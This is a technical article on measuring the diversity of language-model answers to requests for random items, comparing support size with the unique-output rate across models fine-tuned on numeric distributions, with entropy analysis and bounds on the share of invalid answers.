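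The training list contained only 200 names, so each model must have produced more than 240 outputs that were not on it. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' sample of 1,000 names from United States births contained 714 different names. Gemma's 442 names after training are 62% of that count, and its ten numbers are 100% of the ten possible. Dividing by a reference count makes categories more comparable, but for many categories no reference data exist.

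Baldelli and colleagues repeat these tasks but use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of a list of valid answers that the model gives at least once. This share can reach 100% in any category if the sample is large enough, but measuring it accurately requires a complete list. They note that two of the six lists are incomplete, so a model gets no credit for some valid answers.

### Why the count says little about evenness

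The unique-output rate counts each distinct answer once, however often it occurs. If 100 replies contain one city 94 times and six others once each, the rate is 7%. It is also 7% if seven cities occur 14 or 15 times each.

The number of different outputs can greatly overstate the variety a user would notice. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for random first names a total of 37,500 times in early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 214 different names in 7,500 trials, but Amara and Marcus together made up 37% of its answers. The entropy was 4.47 bits, which gives an effective number of 2^4.47, or about 22 names, roughly a tenth of the count.

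Even 22 overstates the variety that a single prompt would produce. The 7,500 trials combine requests for male and female names, two versions of the instructions, and several kinds of random text that Smith added to the prompt to vary the answers. When the instructions asked the model to imagine a flat distribution over all female names from every culture and period, and no random text was added, Sonnet 4.5 replied "Amara" all 105 times. Claude Opus 4.5, given a plain request for a male name, replied "Marcus" all 100 times. Much of the count of 214 must therefore come from changes in the prompt.

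Unevenness lowers the rate when it makes some answers too rare to appear in the sample. This rarely happens with small categories. Baldelli and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday in 80% of its replies to the weekday prompt. If the other six days shared the remaining 20% equally, the rate would barely distinguish this heavily biased model from an unbiased one, because 100 replies would contain 6.8 different days on average, compared with 7.0 for an even choice.

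Reporting entropy beside the rate would reveal such a bias, although entropy estimated from a sample also depends on the sample's size. Smith's two most varied settings, both with Claude Haiku 4.5, had nearly identical entropies of about 6 bits, but one produced 71 different names in 92 trials (77%) and the other 78 in 118 (66%). Sample size probably explains part of that gap, because a model choosing evenly among 168 names would average 71 different names in 92 trials (77%) and 85 in 118 (72%). Sample size also limits the entropy estimate, since 92 replies cannot yield more than log₂ 92, or 6.5 bits, even from a model that chooses evenly among a million names.

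## What happens to both measures when a model is trained to sample more broadly?

Baldelli and colleagues measured top-90% support size and the unique-output rate on 12 open models before and after brief extra training, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The models are Alibaba's Qwen3 in five sizes, Google's Gemma 3 in four, Meta's Llama 3.2 in two and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They range from 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). In the paper's tables, "Base" means a model before the extra training. This label can mislead because the word usually refers to a model without assistant training, and most of these models had already had it.

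Every prompt in the extra training asks for one random number from a named mathematical distribution with stated parameters and ends with "Output ONLY the number." Mathematical distributions make good training material because the correct probability of every answer is known, which isn't true of a request for a random city. None of the training prompts involve cities, names or animals, so the experiment tests whether training on numbers also makes a model spread its answers more widely when asked for a city.

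### The number prompts

The benchmark has 36 families of distributions. Baldelli and colleagues trained on 24 of them, including the normal, exponential, binomial and Cauchy distributions, and varied the parameters to get 1,988 prompts. They tested on the other 12, each at three parameter settings. Some of the test families, such as a normal distribution cut off at both ends, resemble a training family. Others, such as a mixture of four normal distributions with separate peaks, are quite different. Their project page still describes an earlier version of the study with six test families, so its numbers differ from the current ones.

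A normal distribution has infinitely many values, but the training needs a finite list of strings with a probability for each. Baldelli and colleagues write numbers to five decimal places and leave out the lowest and highest 0.1% of the distribution. If the list is still too long, they keep only evenly spaced values, up to 1,001 for one training method and 16,384 for the other. They give each value the probability of the interval around it and add the probability of the tails to the two outermost values.

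The approximation is coarse for distributions with heavy tails. For a standard Cauchy distribution, the range is about −318 to 318, so 1,001 values are 0.64 apart and the middle value gets about 20% of the probability. A model trained on that list learns this coarse version of the distribution.

### Soft-target fine-tuning

A model produces a number token by token, so soft-target fine-tuning has to convert the probabilities of whole numbers into probabilities for each next token. It does this with a prefix tree, which groups the possible outputs by how they begin.

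Suppose the only valid outputs are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model writes one digit at a time. The two outputs that begin with 1 have a total probability of 0.5, and 25 also has probability 0.5, so the first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 or 2 with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. After a 2, the next digit must be 5. The model should end its answer after the second digit. Multiplying the probabilities of an output's two digits gives its original probability, for example 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for 12.

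In general, if p is the text so far and v a possible next token, the target is

q(v | p) = P(output begins with p followed by v) / P(output begins with p).

Real tokenizers may treat "12" as a single token, in which case the tree branches by token instead of by digit.

Training then reduces the gap between these targets and the model's own next-token probabilities, π(v | p). The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

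ℓ(p) = Σ q(v | p) ln [q(v | p) / π(v | p)],

where the sum runs over the valid next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions match. If the model gives the first digit 1 a probability of 0.9 and the digit 2 only 0.1, the loss is 0.51. If it gives each digit 0.45 and wastes the remaining 10% on tokens that cannot start a valid number, the loss is 0.11. The model can therefore lower its loss both by balancing the valid options and by avoiding invalid ones.

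Computing the loss at every branch of a large tree would be slow, so the software draws one output from the target distribution and averages the loss along its path. If it draws 12, it compares the probabilities at the start, after "1" and after "12".

### Hard-target fine-tuning

Hard-target fine-tuning is closer to the way models usually learn from examples. The software draws a number from the target distribution and trains the model to produce that number. For the output 12, the loss is

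−(1/3) [ln π(1) + ln π(2 | 1) + ln π(end | 12)].

A single training example contains no information about 10 or 25, so the model can learn the proportions only from many draws. In this small example, the loss averaged over many draws equals the soft-target loss plus a constant, so the same probabilities minimise both. With few draws, the signal is noisy. Baldelli and colleagues used 32 draws for each prompt, in which the output 10 would appear 6.4 times on average but could easily appear four or nine times.

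This is why the hard-target method needs more training. Each training step uses 32 examples. Soft-target fine-tuning went through the 1,988 prompts three times, which took 189 steps. Hard-target fine-tuning went through them twice, with 16 fresh draws per prompt each time, which took 1,988 steps. On four A100 GPUs, the median training time was 1.8 minutes for soft targets and 18.3 minutes for hard targets.

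Both methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and both use the same settings for every model. But the soft-target and hard-target methods differ in step count and in the length of their number lists, so a gap between their results cannot be attributed to the loss function alone. When Baldelli and colleagues trained four models on soft targets for about 2,000 steps, the median support size fell to roughly the hard-target level or below.

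The models learned the numeric task well. On the 12 unseen families, the typical distance between a model's samples and the target fell by a factor of about two to four. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 25% of the width of the target's middle 90% to 10% with soft targets and 12% with hard targets. The improvement held across four wordings of the prompt.

### Results on the 102 requests

The open-ended test prompts all have the form "Pick a random musical instrument. Output ONLY the answer." The opening verb is "Think of", "Choose", "Name" or "Pick", and the categories range from chemical elements and landmarks to diseases and hobbies. The content is new, but like the training prompts, these prompts ask for something random and for only the answer. The test is therefore good evidence about whether the effect of training carries over from numbers to words, but weaker evidence about whether it carries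 over to requests that don't mention randomness, such as "Name a tree".

The table gives averages over the 102 prompts, with both fine-tuned versions beside the original.

| Model | Support size, original | Soft | Hard | Unique-output rate, original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 711.2 | 501.6 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 | 864.5 | 265.0 | 22.5% | 39.1% | 30.3% |
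| Qwen3-4B | 4.4 | 299.6 | 127.8 | 11.9% | 27.7% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 466.9 | 219.6 | 9.5% | 37.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 536.2 | 194.0 | 10.9% | 49.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.5 | 52.6 | 36.6 | 13.3% | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.6 | 115.0 | 22.9 | 6.9% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.3 | 44.8 | 23.6 | 7.4% | 31.8% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.3 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 5.8% | 40.1% | 30.0% |
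| Llama-3.2-1B | 84.6 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 52.5% | 17.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 85.6 | 78.9 | 36.4% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.0 | 289.0 | 212.4 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 77.1% |

Baldelli and colleagues give a 95% bootstrap interval for each figure, based on 2,000 resamples of the prompts. For the unique-output rate, the intervals extend at most about five and a half percentage points to either side. For support size they can be very wide. The soft-target intervals are 9 to 130 for Gemma-3-1B and 256 to 787 for Qwen3-8B. The intervals do not show how much a second training run, with different random draws, would have changed the model, which could matter for the smaller differences in the table.

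Support size rose on all 12 models after fine-tuning with soft targets and on 11 with hard targets. On Llama-3.2-1B, both changes were far smaller than the uncertainty. Soft-target fine-tuning raised average support size at least tenfold on nine models. The project page's figure of one to two orders of magnitude for every model is too high, since the average only tripled on Llama-3.2-3B.

Across 12 models and 102 prompts, support size rose on 1,101 of the 1,224 model-prompt pairs with soft targets and on 1,089 with hard targets, so a handful of unusual prompts does not explain the higher averages. The median also rose sharply on the four models for which Baldelli and colleagues report it. With soft targets, it went from 5.5 to 466 on Qwen3-1.7B and from 3 to 25 on Gemma-3-12B.

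The unique-output rate rose clearly on eight models. It also rose slightly on Gemma-3-1B, but the intervals before and after training overlap. It fell on Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models, even though support size rose or stayed level. A broad choice of first tokens does not guarantee varied answers, because later tokens can become more predictable.

Before training, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.2-3B were almost identical on both measures, with about 28 or 29 first tokens and a unique-output rate of about 36%. Soft-target fine-tuning broadened support in both models, but the unique-output rate doubled on GPT-OSS-20B and halved on Llama-3.2-3B. The starting values of the two measures therefore cannot predict the effect of the training.

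The three models whose rate fell are all small, with at most 3 billion parameters, but size does not fully explain the drop, because Qwen3-1.7B is also small and it improved. The training settings may have played a part. Baldelli and colleagues chose the number lists and the hard-target sampling schedule in trials on Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and did not tune any settings for individual models. Gentler training might have suited the Llama models better, but they did not test that.

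Even where both measures rose, they rose by very different amounts. Soft-target fine-tuning multiplied Qwen3-14B's average support size by about 150 and its unique-output rate by 4.5. Some of this difference arises because only the rate has a ceiling. But across models, a larger support size did not reliably come with more distinct answers. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-4B ended with almost the same unique-output rate, about 49%, although Qwen3-14B had nearly five times the support size. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest support size, 864.5, but produced slightly fewer distinct answers than Gemma-3-27B, whose support size was 63. Tokenizer differences and very rare first tokens probably explain part of this mismatch.

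Soft targets gave a larger support size than hard targets on every model, but hard targets gave a higher unique-output rate on four of them, including GPT-OSS-20B. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on both the measure and the model.

No human judged the replies to the 102 requests, and both measures count a nonsensical city the same as a real one. They therefore don't show how many of the 38 additional strings per hundred replies from Qwen3-14B a user would accept.

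### A weekday and a city

When asked for a random weekday, for example, the original Qwen3-14B answered "Wednesday" 80% of the time. After either kind of fine-tuning, its most common answer made up about 40% of responses, and the rest were spread over several other days. This is a large improvement, but still far from an even choice, which would give each day about 14%.

If the six less common days shared the remaining probability equally, the unique-output rate for weekdays was already close to its ceiling, so this improvement would barely change it. Under the same assumption, the entropy-based effective number of answers would rise from 2.4 to 5.7, and support size would rise from 4 to 6 if each day has its own first token.

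On the city prompt, the original Gemma-3-27B named one of four cities in 74% of its answers. The share of answers naming those four cities fell to 15% after fine-tuning with soft targets and to 24% with hard targets.

GPT-OSS-20B changed even more on cities and mammals. Its distribution became nearly flat over the answers that Baldelli and colleagues plot, though they plot only the 15 most prominent labels for each prompt. They also picked these prompts and models as illustrations, choosing a strong model from each family, so the table is a better guide than these examples to how often the training works.

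Cities have no natural standard like an even choice among weekdays, so a fall from 74% to 15% shows that Gemma-3-27B's answers are less concentrated, but it cannot show that the model now gives each city the right probability.

### More than a flatter distribution?

Flattening a model's probabilities everywhere, much as a higher temperature does, would also raise both measures, but it would make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. To check whether the training had done this, Baldelli and colleagues measured perplexity (lower is better) on seven collections of text, including Wikipedia articles and web pages. Soft-target fine-tuning lowered perplexity for ten of the 12 models, left it unchanged for Llama-3.2-3B and raised it slightly for Llama-3.2-1B.

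This makes drastic flattening unlikely, but milder flattening is still possible. Assistant training can leave a model overconfident on ordinary text, and flattening an overconfident distribution improves its predictions. The original Gemma-3-12B had a perplexity of 56.6, almost twice that of the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, which suggests it was overconfident. Soft-target fine-tuning lowered its perplexity to 36.3, and some of that improvement could have come from flattening alone.

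The numeric task offers better evidence. Baldelli and colleagues sampled the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 and compared them with the fine-tuned models at temperature 1. For Qwen3-14B, the distance from the target was 0.246 at temperature 1 and 0.209 at temperature 3, compared with 0.097 after soft-target fine-tuning. At temperature 3, no original model produced valid numbers more than 30% of the time. The training evidently did more than flatten the distribution, at least for numbers.

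Baldelli and colleagues did not repeat the temperature comparison on the 102 open-ended requests. Raising the temperature would increase support size without any training, so without that comparison we cannot tell how much of the extra variety in cities and instruments needed training.

### Numbers compared with lists of words

Training on words is a more direct way to get varied words than training on numbers. Zhang and colleagues did this with lists of equally likely valid answers in six categories: numbers, dates, fruits, countries, occupations and baby names. Their loss has the same optimum as the soft-target loss, so the two methods differ mainly in their training data.

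Baldelli and colleagues reran that method on four of their models. To make the test fair, they trained on five categories and tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each category. Their own models had trained only on mathematical distributions. The score was the entropy of the valid answers divided by its maximum, so a score of 1 means the model chose evenly among them.

| Model | Original | Trained on other word and number lists | Soft-target training on distributions |
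|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Practice with numbers spread the models' valid answers about as evenly as practice with lists from neighbouring categories did. Each method scored higher on two of the four models, and the bootstrap intervals overlap on all four. The list method used 900 to 1,250 training steps per test, compared with 189 for the number method. However, the score ignores answers outside the lists, and all four soft-target models gave a listed answer less often than the original models did.

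The list method scored between 0.95 and 0.99 when the tested category was part of the training. The numeric method is therefore more interesting for requests where no list exists. Its weakness there is that the training never shows the model which words are valid answers, so once the model starts to spread its choices, it has to rely on what it learned earlier about cities or instruments.

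## Why can support size and the unique-output rate disagree?

After soft-target fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B needed three times as many first tokens to cover 90% of the first-token probability, but it gave only half as many different answers. Support size counts only the first tokens within the 90% cutoff, while the unique-output rate also depends on later tokens, normalisation and the number of samples. Each of these differences can make the two measures disagree, and small constructed examples show by how much.

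### First tokens and finished answers

Suppose a model always begins its random city with the token "San" and then chooses evenly among 20 endings, such as "Francisco", "Diego" and "Salvador". Its top-90% support size is 1, the lowest possible, but 100 replies would contain an average of 19.9 different cities.

Another model might name only four cities but begin each one in five ways. For Paris, these could be "Paris" and "paris", each with or without a leading space, and "PARIS". If all 20 openings are equally likely, the support size is 18. Normalisation turns the five variants of each city into one answer, so 100 replies contain only four different answers.

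Entropy can account for both cases. Let T be the first token, R everything after it, including the marker that ends the answer, and A the normalised answer. The chain rule for entropy splits the uncertainty about the raw text into two parts:

H(T, R) = H(T) + H(R | T).

H(R | T) is the average uncertainty about the rest of the answer once the first token is known. Normalisation then removes the uncertainty about spelling and formatting, which is H(T, R | A), so

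H(A) = H(T) + H(R | T) − H(T, R | A).

| Model | First token, H(T) | Rest of answer, H(R given T) | Removed by normalisation | Normalised answer, H(A) | Support size | Unique-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "San" with 20 endings | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 1 | 20% |
| Four cities, five spellings each | 3.00 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 18 | 4% |

Both models have a raw-text entropy of 3.00, equivalent to 20 equally likely strings. The "San" model's entropy all comes after the first token, where support size does not measure it, while the spelling model's is all in the first token, and normalisation removes more than half of it. Normalisation can also remove entropy from later tokens. For example, if a model ends half its answers with a full stop, that variation adds to H(R | T), and a rule that ignores punctuation removes the same amount.

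A model can be right to choose among many first tokens but few tokens after that. Peng and colleagues use a toy task in which a model writes three letters, each A, B, C or D, and only six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward: ACD, ACB, BDC, BDA, CAB and DBA. Any of the four letters can start a rewarded sequence, but A must be followed by C, and B by D. Choosing evenly among the six sequences gives an entropy of 1.79, of which 1.33 comes from the first letter. When they trained a model with an entropy bonus, it found all six sequences, but only 48% of its responses earned a reward. The bonus had also spread probability over letters that could not lead to a reward.

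### How much the later tokens contribute

A city name has only a few tokens, so the first can account for much of the variety among outputs. In longer texts, it accounts for a small share. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) extends the chain rule to outputs of any length. It defines canopy entropy as the sum of the next-token entropies along an output until the model stops, averaged over outputs and prompts. The first-token entropy is only the first term in this sum. The paper proves that canopy entropy equals the joint entropy of the output's length and text given the prompt. The exponential of canopy entropy is the effective number of complete outputs.

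They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task, they drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts. They computed each step's entropy over the 100 most probable tokens, so no step could contribute more than ln 100, or 4.6. The instruction-tuned Llama had a canopy entropy of 188 on sentence completion, so the first token supplied at most 2.5% of it. The lowest canopy entropy was 16.2, for the instruction-tuned Gemma on coding, and the first token supplied at most 28% of it.

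Breadth at each token and breadth over whole outputs can also move in opposite directions. On story writing, instruction tuning cut Gemma's effective number of choices per token from 8.7 to 2.2 but raised its canopy entropy from 692 to 892. The tuned model wrote longer stories, and the extra tokens more than made up for the narrower choice at each one.

Different strings may still mean the same thing, so Cheng and colleagues also measured how much outputs to the same prompt differed in meaning. They converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between embeddings. Then they estimated how this average changes with entropy per token, controlling for length, task, prompt and model family. On a log-odds scale, it rose by 0.688 per standard deviation of entropy per token in pretrained models and by 2.011 in instruction-tuned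 ones. If the average distance starts at 0.10, an increase of one standard deviation corresponds to a distance of about 0.18 in a pretrained model and 0.45 in an instruction-tuned one.

The slopes describe an association and come from ordinary instruction tuning rather than training on number distributions, so they cannot predict what happened to the Llama-3.2 models. But if the same token-level uncertainty can occur with such different amounts of variety in meaning, counting first tokens is a poor substitute for looking at the answers.

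### The 90% cutoff and the tail

The measures can disagree even when every answer is a single token and normalisation changes nothing. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.905 and each of 950 others with probability 0.0001. The top answer alone passes the 90% threshold, so the support size is 1. If the top probability falls to 0.895 and there are 1,050 rare answers, it takes the top answer and 50 rare ones to reach 90%, so the support size is 51.

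Only one percentage point of probability has moved, so the expected unique-output rate in 100 samples rises only from 10.5% to 11.4%, a change too small for a user to notice. Conversely, a large change in the tail can leave support size unchanged. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and a second one 10% of the time has a support size of 1 and a unique-output rate of 2%. If the model instead spreads that 10% over 100,000 rare answers, the support size is still 1, but the rate rises to about 11%.

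On average, at most 10% of replies begin with a token in the tail, beyond the 90% cutoff. Even if all of these replies were different, they would add no more than ten different answers per hundred samples. Larger changes in the unique-output rate must involve replies that begin with more common tokens.

### Opposite rankings

The tail can make the two measures rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a lopsided model gives one answer with probability 0.92 and each of 80 others with probability 0.001. An even model chooses equally among five answers. All the answers are again single tokens.

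| | Lopsided model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Top-90% support size | 1 | 5 |
| Unique-output rate, 100 samples | 8.6% | 5% |
| Different answers in 10 samples | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Chance that two replies match | 85% | 20% |

The even model has the larger support size. It also has the higher unique-output rate in any test with up to 51 samples, but the lopsided model has the higher rate from 52 on. The even model is clearly better for someone who asks ten times. The lopsided model has more possible answers, so someone who wanted to collect as many as possible, and could draw thousands of samples, would prefer it.

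### Only one measure has a sampling ceiling

If a model chooses among 100 equally likely one-token answers, the support size is 90 and the expected unique-output rate over 100 samples is 63%. With 1,000 such answers, the figures are 900 and 95%, and with 10,000 they are 9,000 and 99.5%. The last tenfold increase in support adds less than five percentage points to the rate because 100 samples cannot contain more than 100 different answers.

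A ceiling can make an increase look smaller, but it cannot turn an increase into a decrease.

### The three reversals

Soft-target fine-tuning lowered the unique-output rate on Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, even though support size hardly changed on Llama-3.2-1B (84.6 to 86.2) and rose on the other two. Hard-target fine-tuning, a separate training run, lowered the rate by nearly the same amount on each model. The 95% intervals before and after training do not overlap on any of the three models, so an unlucky run or the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the drop.

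Baldelli and colleagues report the pattern but do not isolate its cause. They do not report how long the replies to the 102 requests were or what share were valid, so the explanations below are hypotheses supported by indirect evidence.

The tail beyond the cutoff cannot account for most of the change in Llama-3.2-1B's unique-output rate. The rate fell by about 35 points, from 52.5% to 17.7%, and the tail can account for at most ten of those points.

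Greater unevenness within the top 90% of probability could account for the disagreement. If 93 one-token answers are equally likely, the support size is 84 and the unique-output rate is 61%. If one answer has probability 0.83 and 200 others have probability 0.00085 each, the support size is still 84, but the rate is 17%. If training had moved the first-token distribution from roughly the even case to roughly the uneven one, support size would have stayed level and the rate would have fallen sharply, without any change in the later tokens. The entropy-based effective number of first tokens would show such a shift, since it is 93 in the even case and 3.9 in the uneven one, but Baldelli and colleagues do not report it.

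#### Wordy or malformed answers

Another possibility is that the original models often added other text despite the instruction "Output ONLY the answer", so much of their variety was in the wording around the answers.

Suppose an untrained model begins half its replies with "Here" and continues with a sentence that never repeats exactly. The other half are bare names drawn evenly from ten cities. Its support size is 9, and 100 replies contain about 60 different strings. After training, the model always gives a bare name, chosen evenly from 20 cities. The support size doubles to 18, but the unique-output rate falls from 60% to 20%. Llama-3.2-3B's support size also rose while its unique-output rate fell.

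Length matters because each extra token is another place where two replies can differ. The evidence is mixed on whether entropy per token rises or falls as a text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which entropy per token and the number of errors both grew with length, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that entropy per token declined in pretrained models. In both cases, the total entropy of the raw text rises with each added token unless that token is completely predictable.

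The number prompts provide a partial test because they also end with an instruction to output only the answer, and Baldelli and colleagues do report how many replies to them were valid. The table compares the validity of replies to prompts from the 12 unseen families with the unique-output rate on the 102 open-ended requests, and includes Gemma-3-1B as a check.

| Model | Unique-output rate, original | After soft-target training | Valid numbers, original | After soft-target training |
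|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.9% | 45.3% | 9.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 17.7% | 52.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 18.8% | 62.6% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 13.3% | 16.8% | 69.1% | 67.0% |

Before training, the three models whose unique-output rate fell gave valid numbers least often, while most of the other models did so more than 90% of the time. All three improved greatly after training. On their project page, Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains in weak models may come from better instruction following. In an open-ended test, better instruction following could lower the unique-output rate by removing sentences and stray text.

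The original Qwen3-0.6B's unique-output rate is especially suspicious. The model is the smallest of the 12, yet its rate was the highest, far above those of the larger models in its family. It seems unlikely that the weakest model in the family was the best at naming different cities and instruments.

Results at a lower temperature support the same conclusion for Llama-3.2-1B. At temperature 0.5, which favours a model's most probable replies, only 8.5% of its numbers were valid, compared with 52.7% at temperature 1. Its most probable reply to most number prompts was evidently not a valid number. Some of the numbers it produced at temperature 1 were enormous, which raised its typical distance from the target to more than 60 times the width of the target's middle 90%. These may have been long runs of digits, which would suggest that the model had trouble ending its answers, but a short number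 in scientific notation can be just as large.

Training could have shortened the replies, leaving fewer later tokens that can vary. Every training example was a bare number. In discussing the loss of reasoning ability, Baldelli and colleagues suggest that such examples may push models, especially smaller ones, towards shorter outputs.

#### Evidence against a single explanation

Invalid replies do not always produce a high unique-output rate, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Nearly a third of Gemma-3-1B's original numbers were invalid, about as many as for Llama-3.2-3B, but its unique-output rate was only 13.3%. The test also rejects bare numbers outside the permitted range, so an invalid number is not necessarily a wordy one. A prompt about a truncated normal distribution is harder than a request for a random city, so a model could fail on the numbers and still give tidy city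 names.

There is also evidence of real narrowing in Llama-3.2-3B. Baldelli and colleagues asked each model for 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions whose correct answers should be spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The original Llama-3.2-3B was the most balanced of the 12 models, with a total variation distance of 0.066 from an even spread. The distance was 0.187 after soft-target training and 0.189 after hard-target training. At least 95% of its questions had the right format before and after training, so malformed outputs cannot explain this change. Training may have made its choice of cities less even too.

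On 1,000 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test that sorts ten replies to each prompt into groups by meaning, soft-target training instead increased diversity. The average number of groups rose for all three models, from 5.3 to 6.2 for Llama-3.2-3B, from 7.4 to 8.0 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 7.2 to 8.9 for Qwen3-0.6B. The unique-output rate fell on short requests for only an answer, where a change in formatting would have the greatest effect.

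For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, wordy or malformed answers most plausibly explain much of the original variety. For Llama-3.2-3B, a mix of cleaner formatting and narrower choices seems more likely.

One could check whether training reduced useful variety by extracting the city, animal or instrument from each of the original replies and counting the different valid answers. If the original Llama-3.2-1B named fewer than 18 per hundred replies, training did not reduce its useful variety, despite the 52.5% figure. One could then use the entropy terms to locate any remaining change. For the tokens after the first, one could use Cheng and colleagues' method for estimating canopy entropy, summing the next-token entropies along each of the 100 sampled replies, excluding the first token, and averaging the totals.

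## How much of the added variety consists of invalid answers?

When a model is asked for a random weekday, its first "Blursday" raises the unique-output rate as much as its first "Thursday". Top-90% support size also ignores validity, so the increases that Baldelli and colleagues found after fine-tuning could come from any mixture of valid and invalid answers. When the number of valid answers is known, however, each measure gives a minimum for the share of invalid answers.

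### Two bounds

A first token is valid if at least one valid answer begins with it, and g is the number of valid first tokens. If the top-90% support size is greater than g, the g most probable tokens together have less than 90% of the probability. The g valid tokens cannot have more than that, so invalid first tokens must have more than 10%.

With one token per weekday, g is 7, and a support size of 8 or more reveals invalid openings. If the vocabulary has four acceptable variants of each day, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, g is 28. The argument works at any threshold, so a top-50% support size above g would mean that invalid openings hold more than half of the probability. The sorted probabilities give the sharpest version:

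invalid share ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_g).

A similar bound applies to finished answers. Suppose N replies contain D different strings after normalisation, and the category has M valid answers. At least D − M of the strings are then invalid, and each appears in at least one reply, so at least (D − M)/N of the replies are invalid. If 100 replies to the weekday prompt contain 20 different strings, at least 13 replies are invalid. M must also be counted after normalisation, so it rises from 7 to 14 if abbreviations such as "Wed" are valid and the normalisation rule does not merge them with the full names.

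The table compares a uniform choice among the seven days of the week with a hypothetical model that names each day 12% of the time and spreads the other 16% over 400 invalid one-token answers.

| | Even choice of weekdays | Weekdays plus 400 invalid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-90% support size | 7 | 157 |
| Unique-output rate, 100 samples | 7% | 22.7% |
| Actual invalid share | 0% | 16% |
| Minimum from the sorted probabilities | 0% | 16% |
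| Minimum from the number of strings | 0% | 15.7% |

The second model scores far higher on both measures, although it is a worse choice for anyone who wants a weekday. The bounds work well here because there are many different invalid answers and each is rare. They fail completely for a model that always gives the invalid answer "January", which has a support size of 1 and a unique-output rate of 1%.

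The second bound is also useless for cities, since there are far more cities than samples. Countries are an intermediate case. The bound never applies to them, because there are 195 countries and only 100 samples, but choosing evenly among valid countries gives 78 different ones on average, and no other way of choosing gives a higher average. The standard deviation is about 3, so if a model produced 90 different strings, some of them would almost certainly not be countries.

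### Why temperature cannot pick out the valid answers

Raising the temperature increases both measures without any training, but it cannot favour valid tokens over invalid ones. For two tokens a and b with logits z(a) and z(b),

p(a) / p(b) = exp((z(a) − z(b)) / τ).

If a has the larger logit, this ratio is above 1 at every temperature. Suppose that after the weekday prompt the invalid token "Today" has a logit of 6 and "Monday" has a logit of 5. "Today" is 2.7 times as likely as "Monday" at temperature 1, 1.6 times at temperature 2 and 1.2 times at temperature 5. Raising the temperature narrows the gap but never makes "Monday" the more likely token, and it also makes the many invalid tokens in the tail more likely.

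Validity can fall quickly, as Baldelli and colleagues found in their temperature tests on number prompts. The table gives the share of replies that were valid numbers for the 12 unseen families of distributions.

| Model | Original, temperature 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Soft-target fine-tuned, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 95.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.9% | 99.0% | 77.9% | 17.7% | 99.8% |
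| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0% | 62.6% | 24.5% | 2.0% | 89.2% |

At temperature 5, every original model gave almost no valid replies. At lower temperatures, the share of valid replies varies widely between models, so a setting that works well for Qwen3-14B can leave GPT-OSS-20B with few valid replies.

Baldelli and colleagues also gave temperature an unrealistic advantage by choosing, after seeing the results for each prompt, the temperature that brought the original model's numbers closest to the target distribution. Both fine-tuned versions were still closer on 10 of the 12 models. The distance measure also favors temperature because it covers only valid numbers. At a temperature of 3, the one they chose most often, at least 70% of the replies were invalid and were excluded from the score.

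Zhang and colleagues note that their original models would need a temperature above 10 to match the trained models' entropy on random numbers and baby names. Most of the output at that temperature would probably be gibberish, so equal entropy would not mean equally varied names.

### Valid and invalid tokens in the tail

High temperatures would be less of a problem if every valid token ranked above every invalid one, because software could then cut off the list just below the last valid token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this property order calibration. To test for it, they added a token to a partly written answer and had a model finish the answer with its most probable tokens. A second model, Qwen3.5-35B, graded the finished answer's grammar, sense and overall quality from 1 to 10. The added token counted as valid if the answer scored at least 9 on all three.

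For an open request such as one for a story, a very large support size can include real variety as well as errors. In one test, a story began with "In". The most probable next token, "2045", led to a story with an overall score of 10. The token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and scored 7. The token at rank 507 completed the word "Inebriated" and scored 10, while the one at rank 508 was a Chinese word that scored 5. Even at rank 35,007, "Darth" led to a story about Darth Vader's castle that scored 10. A cutoff at rank 100 would exclude many good openings, but raising it to 40,000 would admit many bad ones.

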